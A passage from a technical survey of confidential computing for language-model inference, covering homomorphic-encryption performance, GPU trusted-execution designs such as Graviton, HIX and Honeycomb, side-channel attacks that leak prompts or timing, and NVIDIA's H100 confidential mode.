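| Yu and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | One generated token | 1 A100 | 97 s |

The last three times are estimates. Park and colleagues timed one layer and multiplied by 32, and they left out the choice of the next token. Yu and colleagues added up the times of separate modules. Most of Park and colleagues' long prompt is public, which suits a user who can put the sensitive part at the end, for example a patient's details after general instructions.

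The polynomials have little effect on accuracy. Yu and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B scored 71.6% with them and 71.3% without them on MRPC, which asks whether two sentences mean the same thing. The model also predicted Wikipedia text equally well with and without them. Jayashankar and colleagues found that their encrypted BERT-Base matched the unprotected model's 69.3% on a reasoning test, but they could check Llama only with multiple-choice questions because the 128-token limit ruled out standard benchmarks.

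### Are TEEs the only practical option?

Chrapek and colleagues wrote in 2025 that TEEs "currently provide the only viable method for protecting LLM inference". They argued that homomorphic encryption can slow computation by a factor of up to 10,000 and takes minutes even for simple image networks, and that multi-party computation has similar problems.

The evidence about image networks is out of date. Jayashankar and colleagues classified a small image with ResNet-20 in 0.46 seconds on one B200, and in 2021 CryptGPU ran the much larger ResNet-152 in only 26 seconds. Language models have also sped up quickly. THOR, a 2025 system, took 602 seconds to run BERT-Base on one A100, while You and colleagues ran THOR's algorithm on the same type of GPU in 24.6 seconds.

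For a chatbot, however, the claim still holds. The fastest decode time in the table, 33 seconds per token, is 165 times Chrapek and colleagues' target of 200 milliseconds, so a 100-token answer would take 55 minutes. Prefilling a 128-token prompt on one H100 took You and colleagues 94.5 seconds, about 3,000 times the 0.03 seconds that Jayashankar and colleagues measured without encryption. In Chrapek and colleagues' tests, a confidential H100 lost only 4 to 8% of its throughput.

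The claim is too strong for work that can wait. Jayashankar and colleagues suggest that a hospital could assess genetic risks this way, or that a law firm could search a client's files for relevant documents. The hospital's use seems more realistic, since it involves a single result and the model can be small. The law firm would have to process many short passages, because 128 tokens is only about 100 words. At the 85.3 seconds per prompt that You and colleagues report on one RTX PRO 6000, eight such GPUs working separately would need about 12 days to read 100,000 passages of that length with Llama 3 8B. That is expensive, but a firm that isn't allowed to show the files to anyone might accept it.

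### What cryptography still assumes

The main advantage over a TEE is that the user does not have to trust a chip maker, its signing keys or its firmware. Homomorphic encryption also protects against physical attacks on the server, because someone who taps its memory finds only ciphertexts. With secret sharing, an intruder would have to break into two servers to recover the data.

Without trusted hardware, the user has to trust other things. Homomorphic encryption depends on the underlying mathematical problem staying hard and on the client's device keeping the key safe. CryptGPU depends on its servers not colluding, which no measurement can confirm. A contract can forbid collusion, but a court order or a break-in at two of the companies running the servers would expose the model and data.

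Like Slalom, these homomorphic systems leave the weights in plaintext on the server, so they suit a provider that serves its own model. A company that wants to keep its model secret on rented machines would need another method, such as CryptGPU's secret sharing.

Like CryptGPU, the homomorphic systems assume an honest-but-curious server. The client could not tell whether the server had run a smaller model, whereas a TEE user can check the attestation. The server also sees the length of the prompt, the number of tokens it generates and which model the client uses.

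Even an honest server can produce errors, because the polynomials are accurate only within a range chosen from sample texts. Fan and colleagues warn that future inputs may fall outside this range, and they add safety margins and checks for values that do.

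## Graviton: building the protected environment into the GPU

Masks, scrambled weights and homomorphic encryption all keep readable data away from the GPU. Alternatively, the GPU can compute on readable data while preventing the host from accessing it, as a TEE does on a CPU. Wang and Oswald trace research on such GPUs back to Graviton, a 2018 design by Volos and two colleagues. Two of the three worked at Microsoft Research.

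In Graviton's threat model, the attacker controls all the host's software, including the GPU driver, and has physical access to the server, including its PCIe and memory buses. The user's application runs in a TEE on the CPU. Volos and colleagues trust the CPU and GPU chips and their firmware. They exclude denial of service and side channels, including the timing of GPU work.

### How a driver can read another program's data

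An ordinary GPU relies on the driver to keep programs apart. Each program has a *context*, which holds its GPU memory and other resources, and submits commands through queues called *channels*. Every channel has its own page tables, which translate the program's virtual addresses into physical locations in GPU memory. The driver writes the page-table entries, and the GPU does not check whether they are legitimate.

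Suppose a hospital's program keeps patient data in physical page 900, and its page table maps virtual page 5 to that page. In an attack called *page aliasing*, a hostile driver starts a second program and maps its virtual page 12 to page 900 as well, so the second program can read the patient data. Encrypting the PCIe traffic would not prevent this, because the data are already in GPU memory in plaintext. Running the hospital's program in an enclave would not prevent it either, because the driver is outside the enclave. The driver could also reassign page 900 to another program without erasing it first.

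Graviton still lets the driver decide where data should go, but the driver can no longer write the page tables itself. It has to send each change to the GPU's command processor, which checks the change before making it.

### Opening a protected session

The application runs in the CPU's TEE and uses Graviton's version of the CUDA runtime, which runs there too. The runtime first has to make sure it is connected to a genuine GPU, since the driver could substitute a software imitation.

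1. The manufacturer burns a secret device key into fuses on the GPU. Each time the GPU starts, it generates a new attestation key and signs the public half with the device key. A certificate authority checks this signature against the manufacturer's list of public device keys and issues a certificate.
2. The runtime creates its own key pair and sends the public key to the GPU with a request for a protected channel.
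3. The command processor generates a secret *channel key* and encrypts it with the runtime's public key. It puts the result in a report with a hash of that public key, the firmware version and a flag that shows whether debugging is on. It then signs the report with the attestation key.
4. The runtime checks the certificate and the signature, and compares the hash with that of its own public key. If everything matches, it decrypts the channel key.

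All these messages pass through the untrusted driver. If the driver replaced the runtime's public key with its own to learn the channel key, the hash in the report would be wrong and the runtime would stop.

From then on, the runtime encrypts every command with AES-GCM, using the channel key and a counter that exposes commands the host has dropped, repeated or reordered.

### Checking who owns each page

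Graviton divides GPU memory into three regions. The host can access the *unprotected* region directly and uses it for things like synchronization buffers. The *protected* region holds page tables, code and data, and only the GPU's engines can access it. The *hidden* region is reserved for the command processor, which uses it to store the channel keys and a table of each page's owner. The table needs 8 bytes for every 4-kilobyte page, or 12 MB on a GPU with 6 GB of memory.

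If the driver now tries to map the second program's virtual page 12 to physical page 900, the command processor finds that page 900 belongs to another context and rejects the command. If the requested page is free, it writes the entry and records the new owner. It also returns a summary of the mapping, authenticated with the channel key, so the runtime can check that the driver chose a page in the protected region.

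To take a page back, the driver needs an authorization code that only a holder of the channel key can compute. The runtime erases the page before it issues the code. Because the runtime may not survive a crash, the command processor also accepts an unauthorized request to close a whole channel, but it erases the channel's pages first. A hostile driver can therefore stop a program but cannot read the data it leaves behind. However, the driver can no longer move data to close gaps in GPU memory, so free space may become fragmented.

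### Encrypted copies and authenticated launches

The data also have to cross PCIe, and Graviton decrypts them with an ordinary GPU program. The runtime copies this program into protected memory in plaintext, since it contains no secrets. It then requests a hash of that memory from the command processor and compares it with the expected value to check that the host did not alter the program on the way.

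For each transfer, the runtime encrypts the data with a new key and puts the ciphertext in a staging buffer. One encrypted command makes the copy engine move the ciphertext into protected memory. A second encrypted command launches the decryption program and carries the data key and the expected authentication tag. The program checks the tag before it replaces the ciphertext with the plaintext.

The runtime sends the application's kernel code in the same way. It then launches each kernel with an encrypted command that contains the code's address and the parameters, so the host cannot substitute a different kernel or change the inputs.

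### Which hardware changes

Graviton needs new functions in the command processor, a device key in fuses, and circuits for generating keys and signing reports. The PCIe controller must also block the host's access to the protected and hidden regions, which takes only a simple address comparison. The CPU and the GPU's cores, memory controller and address-translation unit stay the same.

The changes are this small partly because Graviton checks ownership when a mapping changes, not each time a kernel reads memory. Thousands of GPU threads read memory at once, and Volos and colleagues argue that checking every address translation, as SGX does, would leave much of the GPU idle.

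The other reason is that Graviton does not encrypt GPU memory. Encrypting it and checking it for tampering would use memory space and bandwidth. Volos and colleagues consider these protections unnecessary because recent server GPUs have their memory inside the GPU's package, and they trust memory located there. They acknowledge that whoever assembles the package could insert a malicious chip between the GPU and its memory, but they leave this attack out of scope.

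This assumption is reasonable for data-centre GPUs but not for most consumer cards, whose memory chips are soldered to the circuit board around the GPU. Volos and colleagues ran their own tests on cards of this kind. NVIDIA later made the same assumption for its H100. Chrapek and colleagues report that the H100's memory is unencrypted, although Wang and Oswald's survey lists it as encrypted. The survey also describes LITE, a design that keeps data encrypted in GPU memory until software decrypts them just before use.

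### What the emulated version cost

No GPU had these features, and outsiders could not reprogram the command processor. Volos and colleagues therefore ran an open-source driver and CUDA runtime on real NVIDIA cards and emulated the new commands. Their software translated each one into existing commands that interrupted the host's CPU, which then carried out the checks. The application and runtime did not run in an enclave, so the results exclude the overhead of the CPU's TEE.

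On a GTX Titan Black, Graviton's overhead was 17% for training and testing an image classifier on CIFAR-10, 33% for a network trained on handwritten digits, and 26% for a program that prices stock options. The 17% figure is based on the assumption that the command processor has a hardware decryption engine. Without one, training alone was 53% slower, because the classifier launches many short kernels and the emulator took 3 microseconds to decrypt each launch command. Volos and colleagues estimated that a hardware engine would take about 30 nanoseconds.

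Graviton identifies encrypting and decrypting traffic as the main source of overhead. Copying 64 MB took 177 milliseconds instead of 11, and over three quarters of that time went to hashing on the CPU and decryption on the GPU. Neither processor had special instructions for its task. The digit network was affected most because it did little computation for each batch of data. The option-pricing program, by contrast, ran one long kernel per batch and lost time mainly when setting up its context and loading its code.

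These networks are tiny by current standards, so the percentages are a poor guide to language models. The time per launch is more informative, and it was 9.2 microseconds for a protected launch in the emulator. At that rate, the 181 launches per token in Asad and Grunseid's imitation transformer would take about 1.7 milliseconds.

### HIX: moving the driver into an enclave

*Heterogeneous Isolated Execution for Commodity GPUs* (Jang, Tang and colleagues, 2019) describes HIX, a design that, unlike Graviton, works with an unmodified GPU. HIX moves the part of the driver that controls the GPU into an SGX enclave. The operating system can then no longer access the GPU, so it cannot edit the GPU's page tables.

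HIX changes the CPU side to guarantee this. Software controls a GPU by reading and writing certain memory addresses, and the hardware forwards these reads and writes over PCIe. HIX adds SGX instructions that reserve these addresses for one enclave, and the CPU checks the reservation whenever it loads a new address translation for them. HIX also modifies the PCIe root complex, the component that connects the CPU to its devices, so that the operating system cannot redirect the GPU's traffic. If the host kills the enclave, nobody can use the GPU until the machine restarts, which clears the GPU's memory.

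The user's application runs in a second enclave and sends its requests to the first. The application encrypts its data once. The GPU copies the ciphertext from shared memory and decrypts it with a GPU program, as in Graviton.

In HIX's threat model, the attacker controls the operating system and hypervisor but cannot tamper with the hardware. An unmodified GPU executes any command that arrives over PCIe, so someone with a device on the bus could inject commands and bypass the enclave. Jang and colleagues accept this weakness in order to leave the GPU unchanged.

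The evaluation emulated the CPU changes in a virtual machine connected to a real GTX 580. Nine programs from the Rodinia benchmark suite ran 26.8% slower on average than without protection. The slowdown depended mostly on how much data a program moved. With protection, multiplying two large matrices took 6% longer, while adding them took more than twice as long, because addition does very little computation on each number. A path-finding program that transfers 256 MB slowed the most, taking about two and a half times as long.

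### Honeycomb: checking GPU programs before they run

*Honeycomb* (Mai, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) avoids new chip designs by examining each kernel before the GPU runs it. A validator program reads the kernel's machine code and tries to prove that every memory access stays within the regions the application is allowed to use.

For example, suppose a kernel fills an array with a constant. It runs in 128 blocks of 256 threads, and each thread writes four bytes to the address

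base + 4 × (256 × block + thread).

The block number is at most 127 and the thread number at most 255, so the last write starts 131,068 bytes after the base. The kernel is safe if the whole 131,072-byte array lies inside the application's private region. The base isn't known in advance, so the validator records this condition and Honeycomb checks the actual value at each launch. The validator can't verify an access like a[b[i]], where the position depends on data in memory, so the developer has to add a check to the kernel itself.

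Two small monitors enforce the rest. One runs inside the application's confidential virtual machine, where it encrypts transfers and allows only validated kernels to start. The other runs beneath a separate virtual machine that contains the GPU driver. It intercepts everything the driver sends to the GPU and tracks page ownership, as Graviton's command processor does. Honeycomb's security therefore does not depend on trusting the driver or the operating system.

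The attacker controls all other software and can eavesdrop on PCIe traffic. Honeycomb trusts GPU memory for the same reasons as Graviton, and assumes a protected connection to the GPU. AMD's SEV-TIO, which extends SEV-SNP to devices, could provide one. On older servers, Honeycomb would need tamper detection to deal with physical attacks.

Mai and colleagues tested Honeycomb on an AMD RX6900XT, another consumer card with its memory outside the package. Inference with BERT-base was 2% slower, and training a small GPT-2 model was no slower. Both workloads spend most of their time on matrix multiplication, whose regular access patterns the validator could verify without adding checks. An edge-detection program slowed the most, by 27%. Validating all 67 kernels of the GPT-2 program took 162 milliseconds and was needed only once, but the kernels required 1,529 conditions on their inputs, which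 Mai and colleagues generated largely with a script. The prototype did not yet encrypt the memory of the driver's virtual machine, so it lacked part of the intended protection.

Static checking also lets applications safely share data on the GPU. Two protected programs that processed a video frame one after the other took 0.68 milliseconds when they passed the frame directly through GPU memory, and 18.6 milliseconds when they passed it through an encrypted buffer on the host.

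### Changing the hardware or trusting more software

Two other designs need no new hardware, but their threat models exclude physical attacks. In *Building a Lightweight Trusted Execution Environment for Arm GPUs*, Wang, Deng and colleagues describe StrongBox, which uses Arm's TrustZone to protect GPUs that share memory with the CPU, as in phones. Its performance overhead is 4.7 to 15.3%. In *Building GPU TEEs using CPU Secure Enclaves with GEVisor*, Wu, Tian and Kim (2023) combine SGX with a hypervisor of about 3,800 lines and formally verify the hypervisor's security properties. Their design has an average overhead of 13.1% for deep learning.

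| Design | Hardware changes | Trusted software besides the application | Attacker can tap PCIe | Reported overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graviton | GPU command processor and PCIe controller | CUDA runtime, GPU firmware | Yes | 17–33% |
| HIX | CPU and PCIe root complex | GPU driver, user library, GPU firmware | No | 26.8% on average |
| Honeycomb | None, given a protected PCIe connection | 82,738 lines of monitors, validator and supporting code, GPU firmware | Yes | Up to 27%, 0–2% for language models |

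The overheads don't show which design is fastest. As Wang and Oswald point out, the teams used different platforms and conditions, and some emulated their hardware.

The difference in trusted software matters more. HIX protects the driver from the operating system but still depends on the driver being correct. The driver could have from 39,000 to 2 million lines of code, by Wu and colleagues' count. Mai and colleagues found five security bugs in AMD's driver while building Honeycomb, so relying on the driver is a real risk. Honeycomb's trusted code is about one-eighteenth the size of the Linux kernel and AMD driver that an ordinary system relies on. However, a mistake in Honeycomb's validator could let a hostile GPU kernel read other programs' data. Wang and Oswald caution against judging security by the size of the trusted code alone.

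Graviton needs the least new software on the host, but only a GPU manufacturer could build it. HIX has a similar problem because it requires changes to Intel's processors, though not to the GPU. Wu and colleagues add that a hardware flaw may remain until the next generation of chips, whereas developers can fix a flaw in a monitor or validator with an update. A cloud company that already owns its GPUs can only use a software design. However, a GPU with its own key and encryption has a clear advantage against an attacker who can open the server, because it doesn't depend on anything outside its package to keep commands authentic.

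### What only a chip maker could supply

Before any commercial product existed, Graviton showed on paper that a GPU could isolate programs without changing its cores or memory system and without trusting the driver. In emulated tests, the main sources of overhead were data transfers and kernel launches. Researchers outside the GPU companies could do little more. For example, Mai and colleagues found no public description of how AMD's card starts up, so they recorded a normal startup and had their monitor enforce the same sequence.

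A remote user has no firm basis for believing that a GPU is genuine unless its manufacturer puts a secret key into each chip, publishes the matching public keys and signs the firmware. Even NVIDIA could not add full protection to a finished design. Its engineers write in Communications of the ACM that, in a trial with Microsoft, the earlier Ampere GPUs could keep data secret but not code, and could not prevent tampering with either. They requested the missing features late in the hardware development of the next-generation H100. NVIDIA says that the H100 has a root of trust on the chip and produces signed evidence of how it started, and that its confidential mode also required new firmware, microcode and driver code.

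Unlike Graviton, which leaves the driver untrusted, NVIDIA runs the driver inside the customer's confidential virtual machine. Gu and colleagues explain that this virtual machine has full power to configure the GPU. Anyone who breaks into it can therefore also defeat the GPU's protection.

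## Telekine: what the timing of GPU work reveals

Graviton encrypts every command and transfer, but the encrypted messages still pass through the host. The host can record when it forwards a kernel launch, and it receives an interrupt when the kernel finishes, so it can time the GPU's work without reading any of it. Graviton's threat model excludes such timing. *Telekine* (Hunt, Jia and colleagues, 2020) showed that these times alone reveal something about an encrypted image.

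### Guessing an image from kernel times

The attack in the Telekine paper targets ResNet50 classifying ImageNet images. Each layer of the network corresponds roughly to one GPU kernel. The attacker runs their own images through the network, records how long each kernel takes, and trains a second model to predict an image's class from these times. The attacker doesn't need the victim's training data or access to the GPU's internal state.

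With two possible classes, the second model guessed correctly 78% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Its accuracy was 55% for three classes and 42% for four. With 30 classes it was only about 6%, though that is still more than 1.9 times chance. Processing several pictures together made the leak worse. When a batch held 32 pictures of the same class, the attacker picked the right class out of four 65.4% of the time.

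Hunt and colleagues suspect that multiplications by zero take a different amount of time from other multiplications. This fits their finding that the attack's accuracy fell almost to chance on a network whose weights were all zero. The network's total running time revealed almost nothing, so the information is in the times of individual kernels. The experiments used AMD GPUs, and the attack was much weaker in preliminary tests on NVIDIA GPUs. These results show that the leak exists, but they are little help in estimating its size on a current NVIDIA GPU.

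### Sending everything at a fixed rate

Telekine, the defence in the same paper, requires a GPU with a TEE like Graviton's. It moves the CPU side of the program, including the GPU library, from the cloud server to the client's machine. Hunt and colleagues chose this over a TEE on the server's CPU because Intel's and Arm's TEEs do not protect against side channels. Only a small untrusted program, the relay, runs on the server's CPU and forwards encrypted messages to the GPU.

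To process an image, Telekine takes these steps:

1. A library on the client intercepts the program's GPU calls and reduces them to two kinds of command, data copies and kernel launches.
2. It splits or pads every copy to 1 MB and every launch command to 320 bytes.
3. It sends the commands on a fixed timetable. For image networks, it sends 512 launches every 15 milliseconds and copies 1 MB in each direction every 30 milliseconds. If it has nothing to send, it sends launches that do nothing and copies of dummy data.
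4. On the GPU, a small kernel waits until the image has arrived with the right tag, a number that identifies the transfer. It then moves the image to where the program expects it, and the program's own kernels run.
5. A final kernel puts the result and another tag into an output buffer. The GPU can't announce that the result is ready, because the host would see when the announcement came. The client instead keeps fetching the buffer on schedule until the right tag appears.

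The host can still delay messages, but the pattern it sees doesn't depend on the image. Copying data on this timetable uses 533 megabits per second of bandwidth, even when the program is idle.

The GPU needs some features that Graviton lacks. It must hide the interrupts that mark the end of a kernel and accept launches that do nothing. It must also take commands from its queue at a steady pace while a long kernel runs, or the host could watch the queue fill up.

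The host can still distinguish an image network from a graph algorithm, because different kinds of program use different timetables. It can also see the total running time unless the client disguises it.

### Which programs can afford it

Hunt and colleagues measured the overhead on AMD cards without a TEE and used software to imitate the decryption of launch commands. The client and server had a 1-gigabit connection with a 10-millisecond round trip.

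| Workload | Time relative to the unprotected system |
|---|---|
| Training, InceptionV3 | 1.10× |
| Training, ResNet50 | 1.19× |
| Training, DenseNet | 1.22× |
| Inference, ResNet50, 256 images at once | 1.21× |
| Inference, ResNet50, 64 images at once | 1.67× |
| Inference, ResNet50, one image | 13.7× |
| Graph algorithms, one GPU | 1.18–1.29× |
| Graph algorithms, two GPUs | 1.38–1.41× |

The slowdown depends on how much computing the GPU does for each transfer. A test program with 16 MB of input and 16 MB of output took nearly eight times as long when its GPU work lasted 0.14 seconds, but only 22% longer when it lasted 4.4 seconds. At 1 MB every 30 milliseconds, moving the data takes about half a second each way, which is enough to explain both figures. Processing a single image slows in the same way, from 20 to 273 milliseconds. Programs on two GPUs slow down more because data sent between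 them must travel through the client.

Distance also affects training time. With a 50-millisecond round trip, training ResNet50 took 1.62 times as long as it did without protection, and training DenseNet took 2.09 times as long.

Telekine would be a poor fit for a chatbot. The 181 launches per token in Asad and Grunseid's test program would fit into one 15-millisecond slot, but if the client chose each token, the GPU would have to wait for a scheduled transfer and a network round trip before starting on the next one. The client's machine also runs the program and supplies its data, which doesn't suit a provider that wants to keep its weights secret from users. Total running time reveals little about a picture, but it grows with the length of a language model's answer. To hide that length, the client would have to pad its answers to a standard duration.

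### What the tokenizer gives away

Length and timing are the easiest things to observe about a language model. According to *TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026), Carlini and Nasr found that someone who only watches the network can learn limited information from response times, such as the topic of a conversation. The host can observe more, because it also handles the launches and transfers for each token.

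Hornetz and colleagues went much further and recovered the text of prompts. Their attacker controls the hypervisor, and the model runs in an Intel TDX virtual machine. The attack targets the tokenizer, which looks up pieces of the prompt in a table made of many short lists. The tokenizer reads along a list until it finds the right entry. In one version of the table, "Hello" comes after "PAINT", so an attacker who sees the tokenizer read "PAINT", then "Hello", and then stop can tell that the prompt contains "Hello".

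Encryption hides the entries but not their locations. TDX lets the hypervisor temporarily block pages of a CVM's memory, which is meant for tasks such as moving virtual machines between servers. When the CVM tries to access a blocked page, it stops, and the hypervisor can tell which page it was. The hypervisor then measures cache timing to narrow the access down to 64 bytes. Before it can read anyone's prompt, the hypervisor must locate each entry, which took about 4,000 test prompts and six hours. The locations stay valid until the program restarts.

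After this preparation, the attacker needed to observe each prompt only once. Hornetz and colleagues tested the attack on 500 questions and 500 invented personal profiles. For the questions, a second language model cleaned up the recovered text.

| | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity to the original question | 91.5% | 94.2% |
| Questions recovered perfectly | 287 of 500 | 316 of 500 |
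| Profiles that revealed full credit card details | 79.2% | 93.6% |
| Profiles that revealed the Social Security number | 90.8% | 99.8% |

The model ran on the CPU in these tests. Hornetz and colleagues argue that using a GPU would make no difference, because the tokenizer normally runs on the CPU. This is convincing, since a confidential GPU doesn't protect the CVM's memory accesses. The attacker also doesn't need the model's weights, only its vocabulary, which is usually public.

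The tokenizer can hide its lookups with *oblivious RAM*, a technique that makes any two sequences of lookups of the same length look alike. In the simplest version, the tokenizer stores the table in a secret random order and keeps every entry it has used in a small protected list. At each lookup, it searches the whole list. If the entry is already there, it reads an unused dummy entry from the table, so it never reads the same location twice. After a certain number of lookups, it has to shuffle the table again, which is slow.

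*OTRO* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) made this fast enough for a language model. A tokenizer's table never changes, so OTRO keeps several shuffled copies and reshuffles used ones while others handle the lookups. The GPU also begins processing the first part of a prompt while the CPU tokenizes the next. On a TDX machine with an H100, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B produced their first output token as quickly with OTRO as without protection, for prompts of the size seen in production. A more standard form of oblivious RAM made the wait 3.1 times as long on average. The host can still see the prompt's length, so Lee and colleagues propose padding prompts to a few standard sizes to hide the exact length.

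Other steps on the CPU leak in similar ways. *I Know What You Said* (2025) describes a cache attack on the step that looks up each token's vector, which exposes both the prompt and the answer even if a GPU runs the rest of the model. *Detokenization Leaks* (2026) demonstrates an attack on the conversion of output tokens back into text in OpenClaw, a popular agent system that people run on their own machines. Protecting only the prompt's tokenization therefore isn't enough, and OTRO also protects the conversion back into text.

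### Skipped weights and chosen experts

Some ways of speeding up a model make its memory accesses depend on the text. Many of a layer's activations can be zero, and a program can save time by not reading the weights they would multiply. In *SparSEEty*, Jo, Park and colleagues (2026) attacked PowerInfer, which does this, running in a TDX virtual machine. The hypervisor recorded which weights the program read for just 100 positions in the first layer. It then tried likely next words in a copy of the public model until one produced the same pattern.

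The recovered prompts and answers scored above 0.95 on BLEU, which measures how closely word sequences match, with 1 being a perfect match. The monitoring slowed the model by 3.7 to 7.2%. The attack still worked with 400 positions when the victim had fine-tuned the model with a private LoRA adapter. But the model ran entirely on the CPU. Lee and colleagues point out that if the weights were in a confidential GPU's memory, the host could not see which ones the GPU read. On a CPU, a program that read all the weights every time would prevent this leak but lose the gain in speed.

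*Mixture-of-experts* models raise a similar concern. They send each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts, and the choice depends on the text. *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2026) argues that a record of these choices is almost as revealing as the text itself, and recommends treating such records as sensitive. The paper describes its contribution as mainly theoretical and does not explain how an attacker would get these records from a side channel.

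*GATEBLEED* (2025) covers part of that missing step. Its attack identified the chosen expert with 100% accuracy, using a side channel in the matrix unit of Intel CPUs. The test was easy because the model had only two experts, one much deeper than the other. Large models have many experts, usually of equal size. Neither paper demonstrates the complete attack on a confidential GPU. The most exposed systems are probably those that keep experts in CPU memory and copy them to the GPU when needed, since the host could watch the transfers.

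### Contention in shared host memory

An ordinary customer who rents another GPU in the same server can also observe timing, as Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) demonstrated in *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*. The attacker's GPU repeatedly reads the attacker's own buffer in CPU memory and times each read. When the victim's GPU writes to many different pages of CPU memory, the two GPUs compete for the same memory controller and the attacker's reads slow down. The slowdown lasts as long as the victim's model is generating, so its duration indicates the length of the answer.

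Song and colleagues tested five models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, each with part of its data in CPU memory. The estimated and true answer lengths had a rank correlation of 0.95 to 0.998, where 1 means the attacker ranked all the answers correctly by length. These figures come from answers of preset length, in runs where the attacker could separate one request from the next, which was possible in six of nine runs on the three larger models. When the answer length was not preset, the correlation was 0.71 to 0.80.

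The same signal can reveal that a model refused a request if its refusals are shorter than its answers. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the attacker distinguished refusals from answers with 95.5% accuracy, averaged over the two groups. For Qwen2.5-14B, accuracy was 65% and 82% in two runs, and a third run failed. The attack was unreliable on Llama-3.1-8B and found no signal on Mistral-7B, which answered most of the forbidden requests at full length.

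A standard production setup, the serving program vLLM with its KV cache stored in CPU memory, had no measurable leak. It wrote to memory in short bursts rather than continuously, as the vulnerable systems did. Two defences also worked. Placing customers on separate memory controllers reduced the slowdown from 336 nanoseconds to 0.3. Making the victim always write to 256 MB of memory reduced the attacker's accuracy to chance, though Song and colleagues have not measured the overhead in practice.

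They did not show the attack under confidential mode. Encryption alone would not stop it, because the signal depends on when and where the GPU writes. The staging buffer might stop it, since ordinary transfers through an intermediate buffer gave no signal in their tests. But *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes a newer transfer method that removes the staging buffer, so the result could differ between hardware generations.

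NVLink can leak information too. An attack in *NVBleed* (2025) used the GPU's performance counters and delays on the link to recognize which of 18 programs was running. A related attack worked between virtual machines on Google's cloud. NVIDIA disables the performance counters in confidential mode, but that does not prevent the delays.

### Why threat models leave side channels out

According to Gu and colleagues' reconstruction, NVIDIA's threat model inherits its assumptions from Intel TDX and AMD SEV. Hornetz and colleagues report that Intel explicitly excludes side channels in shared hardware such as caches, and that AMD excludes a hypervisor's monitoring of page accesses. Academic designs often exclude side channels too; *SpliTEE*, for example, treats defences against them as a separate problem. Gu and colleagues also found timing and metadata leaks in the path through NVIDIA's driver.

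One reason for the exclusion is that removing every trace of sharing between a CVM and its host would require new chips or slow down the whole system. The two share caches and memory controllers, and the host has to manage the CVM's memory and processor time. The other reason is that developers can protect their own software. In *TDXRay* (2026), a security announcement, Intel replied to Hornetz and colleagues that their attack uses "architecturally permitted observation" of shared resources. Intel said developers can prevent such attacks by following its guidelines, which would mean writing programs whose memory accesses don't depend on secrets.

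OTRO supports Intel's argument for the tokenizer, but a language-model server contains many other components. Hornetz and colleagues object that developers lack practical tools for finding such leaks, let alone fixing them. Hunt and colleagues say that rewriting existing programs in this way is difficult and often slow, and cite a data-analysis system that became 1.6 to 46 times slower. Forough and colleagues list side-channel leakage during token-by-token generation among the field's open problems.

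Intel leaves part of the problem to developers, but TDX does make it harder to follow a CVM instruction by instruction. Hornetz and colleagues suggest going further and letting customers turn off the hypervisor's ability to block pages, a feature many CVMs don't need. TDX currently has no such setting.

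## NVIDIA's confidential GPUs: how they work and what they leave exposed

NVIDIA's H100 was the first commercial GPU with its own trusted execution environment. Its confidential mode entered early access in July 2023 and general release in February 2024, according to the version history of Nertney and Mandakolathur's white paper. The mode requires a confidential virtual machine (CVM) on an Intel processor with TDX or an AMD processor with SEV. The customer's application and NVIDIA's driver run inside the CVM, and most existing programs need no changes.

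NVIDIA has published an outline of the design, but the GPU's firmware and the CUDA library are closed-source. Much of the public detail comes from a study by Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University, presented at MLSys 2026. They added logging to the open-source parts of the driver, loaded modified libraries to record what the closed parts did, and compared the results with NVIDIA's patents. Their server had eight H100s, but they tested only one because its confidential mode then allowed only one GPU per CVM.

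### Signed firmware and shared keys

A hostile host can write its own firmware to the GPU. *Secure boot* keeps the GPU from running it, because each of the chip's control processors starts only firmware with a valid NVIDIA signature. The *boot processor* (NVIDIA's Foundation Security Processor) starts first. The *system processor* (GPU System Processor) manages the GPU and takes instructions from the driver. The *security processor* (SEC2) checks signed commands and erases memory. Gu and colleagues describe this sequence:

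1. Read-only code in the boot processor checks that processor's own firmware. On some boards, a separate security chip checks it too.
2. The driver puts two firmware images for the system processor in unprotected memory. It sends the boot processor the address and signature of the first one.
3. The boot processor copies the first image, checks the signature and starts it.
4. The first image copies the second into GPU memory, checks it and hands over control.

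The images can safely pass through unprotected memory because any change would invalidate their signatures. The boot processor also copies each image before checking it, so the host can't swap it afterwards.

An NVIDIA engineer wrote on the company's forum that the security processor starts last, but Gu and colleagues could not observe that step, which happens inside the chip. It is also uncertain which processor handles the GPU's attestation, since an NVIDIA talk named the boot processor and the company's patents name the security processor. Gu and colleagues think this makes no difference to security, because customers have to trust both processors.

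Next, the driver and the GPU agree on a secret through a Diffie-Hellman exchange. Each sends the other a number, and both can then compute the same secret, but someone who sees only the two numbers cannot. The exchange follows SPDM, an industry standard for secure connections to devices. The driver still needs attestation to establish that the other end is a genuine GPU, because the exchange alone does not show this.

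The driver and the GPU derive 44 keys from this secret. Six protect traffic with the system processor, six protect traffic with the security processor, and the other 32 belong to the H100's eight copy engines, which move data between the CPU and the GPU. Each copy engine has one key per direction for user programs and one per direction for the driver. Because each direction has its own key, the host can't take a message that the CVM sent and return it as if it came from the GPU. The keys disappear when the CVM shuts down or the GPU resets.

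### Closing the GPU to the host

Software normally controls a GPU through *registers*, small storage locations that hold its settings and status. The host can read and write them through a 16 MB range of addresses. In confidential mode, a firewall blocks the host's access to most registers and to the *protected region*, which makes up most of the GPU's memory.

Gu and colleagues tested the firewall with a program that acts like a hostile host and reads the whole register range four bytes at a time, which takes about 4.2 million reads.

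| Result of a read | Ordinary mode | Confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| Non-zero value | 7.94% | 0.02% |
| Zero | 11.81% | 99.78% |
| Error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

In confidential mode, 1,042 fields still returned a non-zero value. NVIDIA deliberately leaves some registers open so that the host can manage the GPU, but there is no public list of what they do. Gu and colleagues ask NVIDIA to explain them. Until it does, outsiders can't tell whether any of these fields are useful to an attacker. More fields could be readable, because a readable register that contains zero looks the same as a blocked one. The scan did not test whether the host could write to any of them.

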